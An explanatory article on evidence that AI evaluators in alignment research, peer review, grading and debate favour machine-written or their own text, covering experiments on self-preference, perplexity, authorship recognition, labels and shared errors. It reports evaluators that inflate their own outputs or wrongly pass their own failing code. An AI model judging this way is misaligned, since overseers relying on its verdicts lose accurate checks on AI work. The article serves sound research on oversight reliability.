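# AI evaluators favouring AI-authored arguments in oversight and alignment research

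## AI evaluators in alignment research and the preference in question

An AI evaluator is a language model whose verdict, score or ranking affects what happens to a piece of work. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now judge arguments, review scientific papers and grade research proposals, and many of the texts they assess come from other language models. Experiments since 2024 have found that these evaluators often favour machine-written text where human readers do not. An evaluator has a pro-AI preference if it gives machine-written text higher marks than the text's quality justifies. "Preference" here means a regularity in scores or choices, whether or not the model wants anything.

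Whether AI evaluators favour AI-authored arguments matters especially in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because many in the field hope to hand much of the work to AI. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the usual reason, which is that the field has more promising directions than people to pursue them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches how such a programme might run. Agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) work with human researchers to study the next, more capable generation of agents. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate looks good enough, the developer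 deploys the agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. As the programme matures, agents propose research directions and assemble the assessments themselves, while the humans act more like a funding body, reading results and allocating resources.

Much of this work is what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy, meaning that it has no clear criterion of success and reasonable experts may disagree about it. For example, whether a finding about a small, safe model carries over to a large one is a matter of judgement, unlike whether a proof is valid. An evaluator's preferences can do the most harm on such questions because there is no known answer to check its verdict against.

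Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that humans cannot easily check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of making effective use of limited human oversight during training, and Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The scarce resource is human time in the first definition and human ability in the second. An AI evaluator saves time immediately, but it makes up for missing ability only if its verdicts are right, which is hard for people who lack that ability to check. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. They also report no documented case of a leading AI company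 using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence on how AI evaluators behave in this role comes mainly from experiments.

### Judge, reviewer and grader

Debate is an oversight method in which two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the debaters as AI systems and the judge as either a person or a weaker model. The judge reads the question and the arguments, then picks a side. Overseers can use the verdict to decide which answer to accept or to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge supply the reward for a stronger model. This kind of training reinforces whatever wins verdicts, including features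 of the prose unrelated to the truth of the answer.

Peer reviewers, who sometimes see authors' names and institutions, help decide which papers are accepted, and so what other researchers read and build on. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that language models already play a growing and largely informal part in this process. The study simulated peer review with models as both editors and reviewers, and attached randomly chosen author identities to the same manuscripts. Papers with a low-prestige affiliation faced a significantly higher risk of rejection than identical papers with a more prestigious one. This is a label effect, in which a statement about who wrote the text changes its score. A preference for machine-written prose can affect scores without any label, because the evaluator is responding to the prose itself.

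A grader works earlier, scoring or ranking proposals for research that nobody has yet done. A funder or laboratory uses the results to decide where to send researchers, money and computing time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, in which a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues built the test because, they say, automated safety research will require models that can come up with and evaluate research ideas. A grader can also decide which methods an automated project may try. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devise training methods to reduce faults such as deception, and an automated review must approve each method before it runs. Mistakes at this stage are unusually hard to notice afterwards because a good proposal that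 fails produces no results, whereas others can still criticise a bad paper that passes review.

### What a score gap can mean

If an AI reviewer gives machine-written papers an average of 7 out of 10 and human-written papers an average of 5, one cannot tell from the gap alone what caused it.

An AI evaluator may have a pro-AI preference, scoring machine-written work above human-written work by more than its quality warrants, whichever model wrote it. It may instead have a self-preference, which raises only the scores of its own output, or a same-family preference, which favours the output of models from its own developer, as when one OpenAI model overrates another's writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) measures self-preference relative to human annotators' judgements. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and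 Jiang, 2025) reports that language models favour résumés they wrote themselves over those written by people or other models.

The machine-written papers may instead be better, in which case the gap is a correct judgement and needs no remedy. Yu (2025) raised this possibility in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter about the experiment described below. Yu pointed out that models write fluently and coherently, while human texts, especially amateur ones, may be less polished even when their substance is equal.

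Experimenters can separate the three preferences by having several models write and the same models evaluate. If every evaluator raises the scores of every model's text, the preference is general. If each raises only the scores of its own text, it is self-preference, and if each raises only those of related models' text, it is same-family preference. Replacing the evaluator with a model from another developer should remove self-preference and same-family preference, but not a preference that all models share. In a debate between two AI systems, a general preference for AI-written text cannot put human text at a disadvantage, because there is none, but self-preference can still affect the verdict.

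No such crossing of writers and evaluators can identify a correct judgement, because better text ought to win with every evaluator. For that, researchers need a reference judgement, an independent standard such as a blind human panel, a known right answer or a later experimental result. Excess preference is the amount by which the evaluator's gap exceeds the gap in the reference:

**excess preference = (evaluator's AI score − evaluator's human score) − (reference AI score − reference human score)**

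Here "AI score" means the average score for machine-written work and "human score" the average for human-written work. If the reviewer gives the papers in the example 7 and 5 and a blind panel gives them 6 and 5, the excess preference is (7 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 1 point. If the panel also gives them 7 and 5, the excess is zero, even though the reviewer scored the machine-written paper two points higher. General leniency doesn't affect the result, because adding two points to every paper leaves the reviewer's gap unchanged.

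The idea has a precedent in *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), which defines AI–AI bias as the extent to which language models' preference for model-written text exceeds that of humans. Both this definition and the formula depend on how well the reference tracks quality. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) treats the average human reviewer's score as correct, while conceding that nobody can know how good reviewers are at choosing the best proposals. The problem is acute in alignment research, where Bowkis and colleagues identify a class of fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, making a human panel's marks a poor measure of quality. A positive excess preference shows that the evaluator favours machine-written work more than the reference does, but this is evidence of bias only to the extent that the reference tracks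 quality.

### The experiment of Laurito and colleagues

Laurito, Davis and colleagues presented the founding experiment in *AIs Favoring AIs*, at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They described it at greater length in a preprint, *AI AI Bias* (2024), and published an enlarged version, *AI–AI bias* (2025), in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They took their approach from studies of hiring discrimination, particularly a 2007 study in which Swedish employers received matched job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. Laurito and colleagues showed a language model two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked it to choose between the items. Unlike the job applications, the prompt included no names or anything else that identified the writers, so any effect of authorship had to come through the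 text.

The published version covers 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human texts were the sellers' product descriptions, the papers' abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. Kulveit and colleagues note, in reply to Yu's point about amateur writing, that sellers often hire professionals and that academics put substantial effort into their abstracts.

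The experimenters controlled what information the writing model received so that its texts would match the content of the human ones. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the writing model received the full text without the abstract, along with a word limit, because its abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, it received only the title and year, so the summaries relied on what it had retained from training and are the least closely matched of the three sets.

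Five models served as both writers and choosers: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The instructions imitated requests a user might make of an assistant, such as recommending one product from a marketplace or picking one of two papers for a literature review. Each chooser first answered in free text, and a second query then extracted its choice. The experimenters left out answers with no clear choice.

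Every pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, because language models often favour whichever option comes first. Llama chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 chose the first film equally often. Reversing the order keeps this habit from favouring either author, but the habit can still hide a preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that automatically picks the first item in 80% of cases and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the rest. The automatic choices split evenly between the two authors, so the overall share for machine-written text is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, although the underlying preference is 90%.

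To get human judgements for reference, the experimenters recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board and assigned six to each set of items. The assistants saw pairs in random order without knowing who had written what, and they could answer "no preference". They judged only texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the comparison between AI and human evaluators covers only texts by those two models.

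When evaluators choose between two texts instead of marking each out of ten, the formula still applies if each text's score is the percentage of times it is chosen. Models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time and the one with the human-written description 11% of the time, a gap of 78 points. Humans chose the product with GPT-4's description 36% of the time. If the other 64% of their choices went to the human-written description, their gap is −28 points, and the excess preference is 78 − (−28) = 106 points on a scale that runs to 200. For GPT-4's abstracts, which models chose 78% of the time and humans 61%, the same calculation gives (78 − 22) − (61 − 39) = 34 points.

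| Writer of the machine text | Item | Models choosing the machine text | Humans choosing the machine text | Excess preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 106 |
| GPT-4 | Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 34 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 74 |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper abstracts | 60% | 49% | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −2 |

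Laurito and colleagues use the difference between the two percentages, which is half the excess preference. This difference is 53 points for GPT-4's product descriptions and 17 for its abstracts. The doubled figures are upper estimates if the human percentages include "no preference" answers in the total, as they did in the preprint. Each excess then falls by the share of undecided answers, which ranged from 8% to 14% in the preprint's data. This correction barely changes the product results but could remove more than half of the excess for GPT-3.5's abstracts.

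Excess preference also combines the models' preference with that of the human choosers, which the percentages show separately. Models chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions 16 percentage points more often than an even split, while people chose them 21 points less often, so more than half of the excess comes from people's dislike of the machine text. With GPT-4's descriptions, most of the excess comes from the models' preference.

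### Two verdicts on similar gaps

The preprint included only the product and paper experiments. It reported a "clear diagnosis" of implicit discrimination for products but called the result for papers inconclusive, even though the models favoured machine-written text in both.

The research assistants preferred the human-written product descriptions but GPT-4's abstracts. In the preprint's counts, they chose the human product description 138 times and GPT-4's 59 times, so the models' preference for the machine-written advertisements evidently didn't reflect quality that people could see. The authors granted that language models might be superhuman shoppers who detect something people miss, but thought a bias peculiar to the models more likely. With abstracts, the assistants leaned the same way as the models, choosing GPT-4's version 167 times and the human version 88 times. GPT-4 might write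 better abstracts than scientists do, in which case at least part of the models' preference would be correct.

The paper also gives a reason that concerns the items themselves. The style of an advertisement is weak evidence about the product, since whoever wrote the advertisement usually didn't make the product. But an abstract is a sample of the paper it describes, so a reader may reasonably take a clear abstract as a sign of a clear paper. Some influence of style on the choice between abstracts is therefore legitimate, though no one knows how much.

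In the published version, Laurito and colleagues adopted the measure that Kulveit and colleagues later defended in their reply, which counts any preference for AI text above the human rate as evidence of bias. By that measure, the models also show a bias on abstracts, though a smaller one. The change is defensible, because a preference can be partly justified and still be too strong, but it makes the result depend much more on the human panel. A rough panel is enough to reveal a problem when people and models lean in opposite directions, but when both lean the same way, the size of the models' excess depends on six assistants whom Laurito and colleagues describe as a small, preliminary baseline. Specialists choosing papers in their own field might have agreed with the models more often, or less. Of the tasks in the experiment, choosing between papers is the closest to what AI reviewers and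 graders do, and its result is much less certain than the one about shopping.

### A shared taste

In the preprint's subtitle, language models favour "their own generated content", which suggests self-preference. The published subtitle refers to communications generated by language models in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested which description fits. The same five models wrote and chose, so the results for each kind of item form a five-by-five grid, with each model's judgements of its own text on the diagonal. Żatuchin treated each cell as the sum of an overall average, the appeal of the writer's text to all choosers, the chooser's general lean towards machine-written text and, on the diagonal only, an own-model premium. In a complete grid, the premium equals the average of the five diagonal cells minus the average of the other twenty.

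For products those averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points. The premium was −1.0 for abstracts and 5.4 for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, which is compatible with no self-preference. The data would almost certainly have revealed a premium of five points, but could easily have missed one of three. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also showed no extra preference for each other's text, though a single pair of models from one developer is too little to rule out a same-family preference. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The calculation uses the original study's public data.

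Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. The experiment therefore suggests a preference for AI-written text, strongly for products and more tentatively for abstracts, with little sign that the models favoured their own writing.

All five models date from 2023 and 2024 and have since been replaced by their developers, so these percentages are historical. The pattern has reappeared in newer systems. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) found in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* that Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored AI-written research proposals about one point higher than human-written ones on a five-point scale, while human reviewers rated the two about equally.

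## Why an AI evaluator may score machine-written work higher

An AI evaluator may give machine-written text higher marks for several reasons. The wording may be easy for it to predict. It may recognise that a machine wrote the text, or learn this from a label. The writer may share the evaluator's mistaken beliefs, or the text may simply be better. These explanations differ in which texts should benefit and what should close the gap, so experimenters can test them separately, although several may act at once.

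Most of the experiments test for self-preference or same-family preference, and compare one model's text with another's. They show how authorship can affect a score, but provide less evidence about whether human writers receive lower scores as a result.

### Familiar wording

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

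**perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)**

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it had been choosing among four equally likely ones. The same text can have low perplexity for one model and high perplexity for another. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model.

If evaluators reward predictable wording, they should rate their own output highly even without recognising it, and rate other writers' text just as highly when they find it equally predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. OpenAI's models did not provide perplexities,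 which measure how unpredictable a model finds a text, so the researchers used six open models and sorted the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At any given difference in perplexity, those four chose their own answers about as often as other models', which suggests that they were responding to predictability rather than authorship.

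Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar pattern among related models. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from the same four families, but no model evaluated its own, so the experiment measures same-family preference. Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four, so even a fair Qwen evaluator would have chosen them more often than the others. To separate bias from answer quality, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the evaluator. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons judged by the Qwen evaluator and 54.4% of those judged by the other three, a lift of 7.6 percentage points, counting ties and reversed verdicts as half a win. The average lift across the four families was 6.7 points.

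Answers from an evaluator's own model family were also much easier for it to predict, with a perplexity of about 2 compared with about 4 for other families' answers. When the researchers added this difference to a statistical model that already controlled for quality, style and length, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability caused that share of the effect, because a third factor could make an answer both easier to predict and more likely to be favoured.

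Perplexity is probably not the whole explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of how evaluators choose between answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between an evaluator's preference and the difference in perplexity. At the same difference in perplexity, the evaluator was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

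This explanation extends to a general pro-AI preference only if models can predict one another's text more easily than human text. That is plausible, but Wataoka and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues all used only model-written answers. If it is true, people who write conventionally should also benefit, and unusual wording should lower any author's score. This could be a particular problem for research, where a new idea may need unfamiliar language. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that high-perplexity text may come from areas the evaluator doesn't fully understand.

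### Recognising a machine author

An evaluator might also work out who wrote a text and let that affect the score. Recent models can certainly work it out. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave 72 models one document at a time, without tools or web access. They asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas, meaning what the author decided to say, such as the claims, events and organisation. The documents came from public collections of peer reviews, essays, news, fiction and academic writing. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered correctly this often:

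| Ideas by | Prose by | Fable 5.2, on prose | Fable 5.2, on ideas | GPT-6.1 Sol, on prose | GPT-6.1 Sol, on ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| AI | Human | 100.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 72.0% |
| AI | AI | 96.5% | 89.2% | 98.6% | 91.3% |
| Human | AI | 81.2% | 99.3% | 79.6% | 96.6% |

Both models were least accurate when a machine had written up or edited a person's ideas. Some of these edits were very light. In one collection, the lightest version changed a median of 2% of the words, so part of the error depends on how much editing makes prose count as the machine's. The results for AI ideas in human prose come from stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas, and may not apply to research papers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were less accurate. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of them, recognised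 AI ideas in human prose only 40% of the time.

Recognition makes bias possible but doesn't prove it exists. Desai and colleagues asked about authorship, not quality, and an evaluator could correctly identify a machine-written paper and still give it the mark it deserves. An evaluator may also prefer machine-written text without recognising it. GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 55% on the prose question, where guessing would give 50%, yet models of that generation already favoured machine-written text in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues. However, that experiment showed the two texts side by side, which makes recognition easier than with a single document.

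To show that recognition affects scores, an experimenter has to change how well a model recognises authorship and see whether its preferences also change. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported the first substantial attempt in 2024, using news summaries by people, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Without further training, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after further training on 500 examples. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated properties, such as length or vowel count, showed the same relationship, which makes it less likely that the training itself produced the pattern.

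All three models showed the strongest self-preference when the alternative was a human summary. But as Wataoka and colleagues point out, the study did not compare the models with human evaluators, so it can't show whether the models were wrong to score the human summaries lower. The study also acknowledged that a correlation could not show that recognition causes the preference.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for the same connection in a setting with known answers. They asked models whether pieces of code would pass certain tests, then compared the verdicts with the actual results. They divided the rate at which an evaluator wrongly passed its own code by the rate at which it wrongly passed code from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For nine open models, the ratio was 1.88 on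 code they correctly identified as their own and 0.72 on code they had written but did not recognise. Predictability alone doesn't explain self-preference here, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of outputs that the evaluators found easiest to predict.

Recognition made much less difference when models checked whether a text had followed simple instructions (ratios of 1.16 and 1.09). Even on code, misjudging a program could lead a model to recognise it as its own, rather than the reverse. Whatever makes the model overlook a fault may also make the program look like something it would have written.

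### Stated labels

If an evaluator's beliefs about who wrote a text affect its scores, then changing the author label should change the scores, and removing the label should remove the effect unless the evaluator can still infer the author.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Their choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Without labels marking selections as a model's own or another's, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average marks. This self-preference fell to only 0.003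 points on a seven-point scale once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each evaluator, and excluded two models whose marks barely varied.

Chae and colleagues then took pairs of selections that an evaluator had rated almost equally and labelled each, truthfully or not, as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the evaluator's own than when labelled as another model's, while the actual author made no detectable difference. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of the ten evaluators gave higher marks to work labelled as their own and lower marks to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised marks for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered marks for work labelled as another model's.

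The researchers repeated the test with 90 AI-written research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten them all in a similar style. The "own" label raised the overall mark by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty mark by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility mark by 0.12. Both labels attribute the proposal to a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how evaluators would treat a human name.

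In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each gave four of Popov's own documents a mark out of ten for their writing. The filename was either neutral or attributed the document to a person (Sergey or Chen) or an AI (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), and each model marked every version 152 times. Compared with the neutral and "Sergey" filenames, an AI's name lowered GPT's average mark by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, but raised Claude's by 0.12. Claude marked documents attributed to its competitors, ChatGPT and Gemini, 0.28 points higher than those with neutral filenames and 0.10 points higher than those attributed to Claude.

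In a second study, Popov used 90 texts written by models from the same three developers. This time, all three evaluators scored the texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when labelled with an AI's name than when labelled with a human name.

The effect varied by document and was sometimes larger than these averages. Claude scored a sample answer to an economics exam 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a competitor's, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. In an informal check, the effect also depended on how the model received the text. Claude's name raised the exam answer's mark from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was part of the prompt sent through one service, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the model opened an uploaded file. The first study used only four human-written documents, so its average effects could easily differ for another set of texts.

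In most of Popov's comparisons, labelling a text as AI-written lowered its score, so these results give little support to the idea that evaluators reward machine authorship itself. If an evaluator treats an author it recognises the same way as one named by a label, recognising a machine author could also lower the score. The evaluator could then prefer machine-written prose while penalising AI authorship, and an experiment with visible labels would measure only the net effect.

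### Shared errors

An evaluator without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so a writer who makes the same mistakes will seem right to it. This can happen even when the wording is unfamiliar and the evaluator does not know who wrote the text. The effect should favour machine-written work only on questions that the evaluator gets wrong, and rewording the text should not remove it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far the mistakes of two models coincide. Accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

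**similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

Suppose two models each get 90% of questions right and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version of the measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

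Nine models then marked 39 models' free-text answers to questions from a difficult test covering 14 subjects, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as right, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But when the two models answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%.

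Goel and colleagues found that a model's marks correlated with its similarity to the evaluator, with an average correlation of 0.84 across evaluators. Some of this reflects accuracy, since a weak model is both less similar to a strong evaluator and more often wrong. After they controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, an AI-written argument that rests on a common mistake could convince evaluators from every developer, and all of them could reject a human argument that contradicts the mistake. That would be a preference for AI-written arguments, although the experiment did not test for one because it included no human writers. The preference would be hard to notice because agreement among several AI evaluators would look like confirmation.

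### Better work

If machine-written work scores higher because it is better, the gap should disappear when the texts are of equal quality. The clearest test uses tasks with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 evaluators compare their own answers with those of seven other models on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

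The models that were best at the tasks also chose their own answers most often, and they were usually right to. On mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own. The models that were best at mathematics would have looked the most biased if the researchers had measured only how often each model chose its own answer.

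The same model did much worse when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, choosing its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model rarely made mistakes. The 86% could reflect a serious bias confined to the cases where an evaluator is most needed, or the model may have been unable to judge any answer to a question it had just got wrong.

### How much of the measured self-preference is real

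Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They took the questions on which an evaluator's own answer was worse than a competing answer, and recorded the probability that it would vote for its own. They then replaced the evaluator's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same competitor, and recorded the probability again. The question is just as hard for the evaluator as before, but its own answer is no longer there to favour. What remains is the difference:

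**self-preference = probability of voting for its own inferior answer − probability of voting for another model's inferior answer**

On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, which was 20.0 percentage points higher than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers an average of 30.6%, which was 5.1 points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers.

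Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Evaluator uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In the reproduction of the 2024 news-summary experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own by roughly 20 points. This casts doubt on the self-preference that recognition was supposed to explain, though it doesn't overturn the original study's correlation between recognition and preference.

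Results varied considerably around the average. Larger models tended to keep more of their measured self-preference after the control, and Llama 3.3 70B kept 23.3 points on general-knowledge questions. The control is also less certain for tasks such as translation, where other AI models decided which answer was worse. Two answers that both lose to the same competitor may still differ in quality.

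More recent models have given mixed results. In the code experiment by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, 20 times the rate of about 2% for code from unrelated models. This is probably partly because stronger models make subtler mistakes, and the researchers found that evaluators had more trouble with the faults of models that were better at coding. But GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's when they counted only tests that both had failed. On a medical benchmark, by contrast, two Llama models judged their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

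Popov's second study also adjusted for how strict each evaluator was and how well each writer wrote. With neutral filenames, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own developer's texts 0.34 points too high on the ten-point scale and Gemini 4 Argon scored its developer's texts 0.55 points too high, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its developer's texts 0.28 points too low. Together with the null result of Chae and colleagues, these findings suggest that self-preference occurs in some models and tasks but is not a general property of AI evaluators.

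Where no answer key exists, researchers can estimate a model's bias towards its own answers by subtracting an independent panel's verdict from the model's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call the panel's verdicts gold judgements. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B. This was higher than the 50.0% Llama gave Qwen, but the panel's figure was 54.5%, so Qwen underestimated its win rate by 2.2 points. The smallest Qwen model, by contrast, overestimated its win rate by 41.7 points.

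Larger models seem less biased in these results, which average over all comparisons. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more biased, but that finding covers only comparisons where the evaluator's own answer was wrong, which become rarer as models improve.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also had another model rewrite both answers in the same style before the evaluators compared them. This reduced the self-preference of one Llama model from 18.7 to 7.2 points, which fits the idea that familiar wording is partly responsible.

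The judgements of the panel, which consisted of three AI models, matched those of human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled comparisons, so the panel is a usable but rough guide to quality. More seriously for this question, the panel may share the preferences of the evaluator it is supposed to check.

### What this implies for a pro-AI preference

If every model has a pro-AI preference, neither the control used by Roytburg and colleagues nor a comparison with a panel of AI models can detect it. In the control, the evaluator's own answer and its replacement would benefit equally, so the difference between them would be zero. The panel would favour AI text as much as the evaluator does, so subtracting its verdict would cancel out the preference. A small remainder in either method is therefore no evidence against a pro-AI preference. The finding that little self-preference survives the control fits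 Żatuchin's analysis, in which models showed hardly any extra preference for their own text.

We also can't conclude that uncertainty explains nine-tenths of any pro-AI preference. Uncertainty looks like self-preference in these studies because they select cases where the evaluator's own answer was worse and count every vote for it as an error. An evaluator that voted at random would appear to favour itself wrongly half the time. In an experiment that compares machine-written with human-written text without this selection, random votes split evenly and produce no gap.

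Uncertainty may still contribute indirectly. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that an evaluator that cannot tell which answer is right may rely on shallow cues instead. If fluent, predictable prose is one of those cues, and machines produce more of it, evaluators should favour machine-written text most on the questions they find hardest.

An experimenter could adapt the control to test this. They would replace a machine-written answer with a human-written one that was equally right or wrong, rather than replacing the evaluator's answer with another model's, and see whether the evaluator's vote changed. This requires knowing which answers are right, so it would work for mathematics and code but not for the fuzzy questions in alignment research.

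## AI judges in debate

In most debate experiments, both debaters are AI systems, so the judge never chooses between a human's argument and an AI's. Debates between a human and an AI would be a good test for a pro-AI preference, because the experimenters often know which answer is right.

### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a version that several later experiments have borrowed from:

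1. The experimenters choose a question, with one right and one wrong answer, and assign an answer to each debater.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument at the same time, without seeing the other's.
3. In each of two further rounds, both debaters read everything written so far and reply. No argument may exceed 150 words.
4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. AI judges do this twice, with the debaters in opposite orders.

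The honest debater is supposed to have the advantage because a false answer must conflict with the evidence somewhere. The dishonest debater has to hide every such conflict from an opponent who only needs to find one and show it to the judge. The judge might never have found it alone, but can check it once someone points it out. For example, if the question is why a captain left his ship and one debater argues that he resigned, the other can quote the line in which the crew locks him out.

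If the honest side has this advantage, training debaters to win should also train them to be honest. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could in every Nash equilibrium of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone.

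The case for debate assumes that the judge can follow a refutation and will reward it. A dishonest debater may prevent the judge from following one by making an argument too complicated to check. A judge that favours AI-written arguments may fully understand a human's refutation and still give it too little weight.

### When a preference for AI text changes the verdict

A simple model shows how large the preference must be to matter. Let p be the probability that the judge picks side A. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are zero when both sides are equally likely to win, and each increase of 1 multiplies A's odds by about 2.7. Then

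**ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (AI_A − AI_B)**

Here a is side A's argument advantage, b is the judge's pro-AI preference, and AI_A and AI_B are 1 for an AI debater and 0 for a human one. The judge's preference adds b to A's log-odds if only A is an AI and subtracts b if only B is. If both are AIs, b cancels and the outcome depends only on the arguments.

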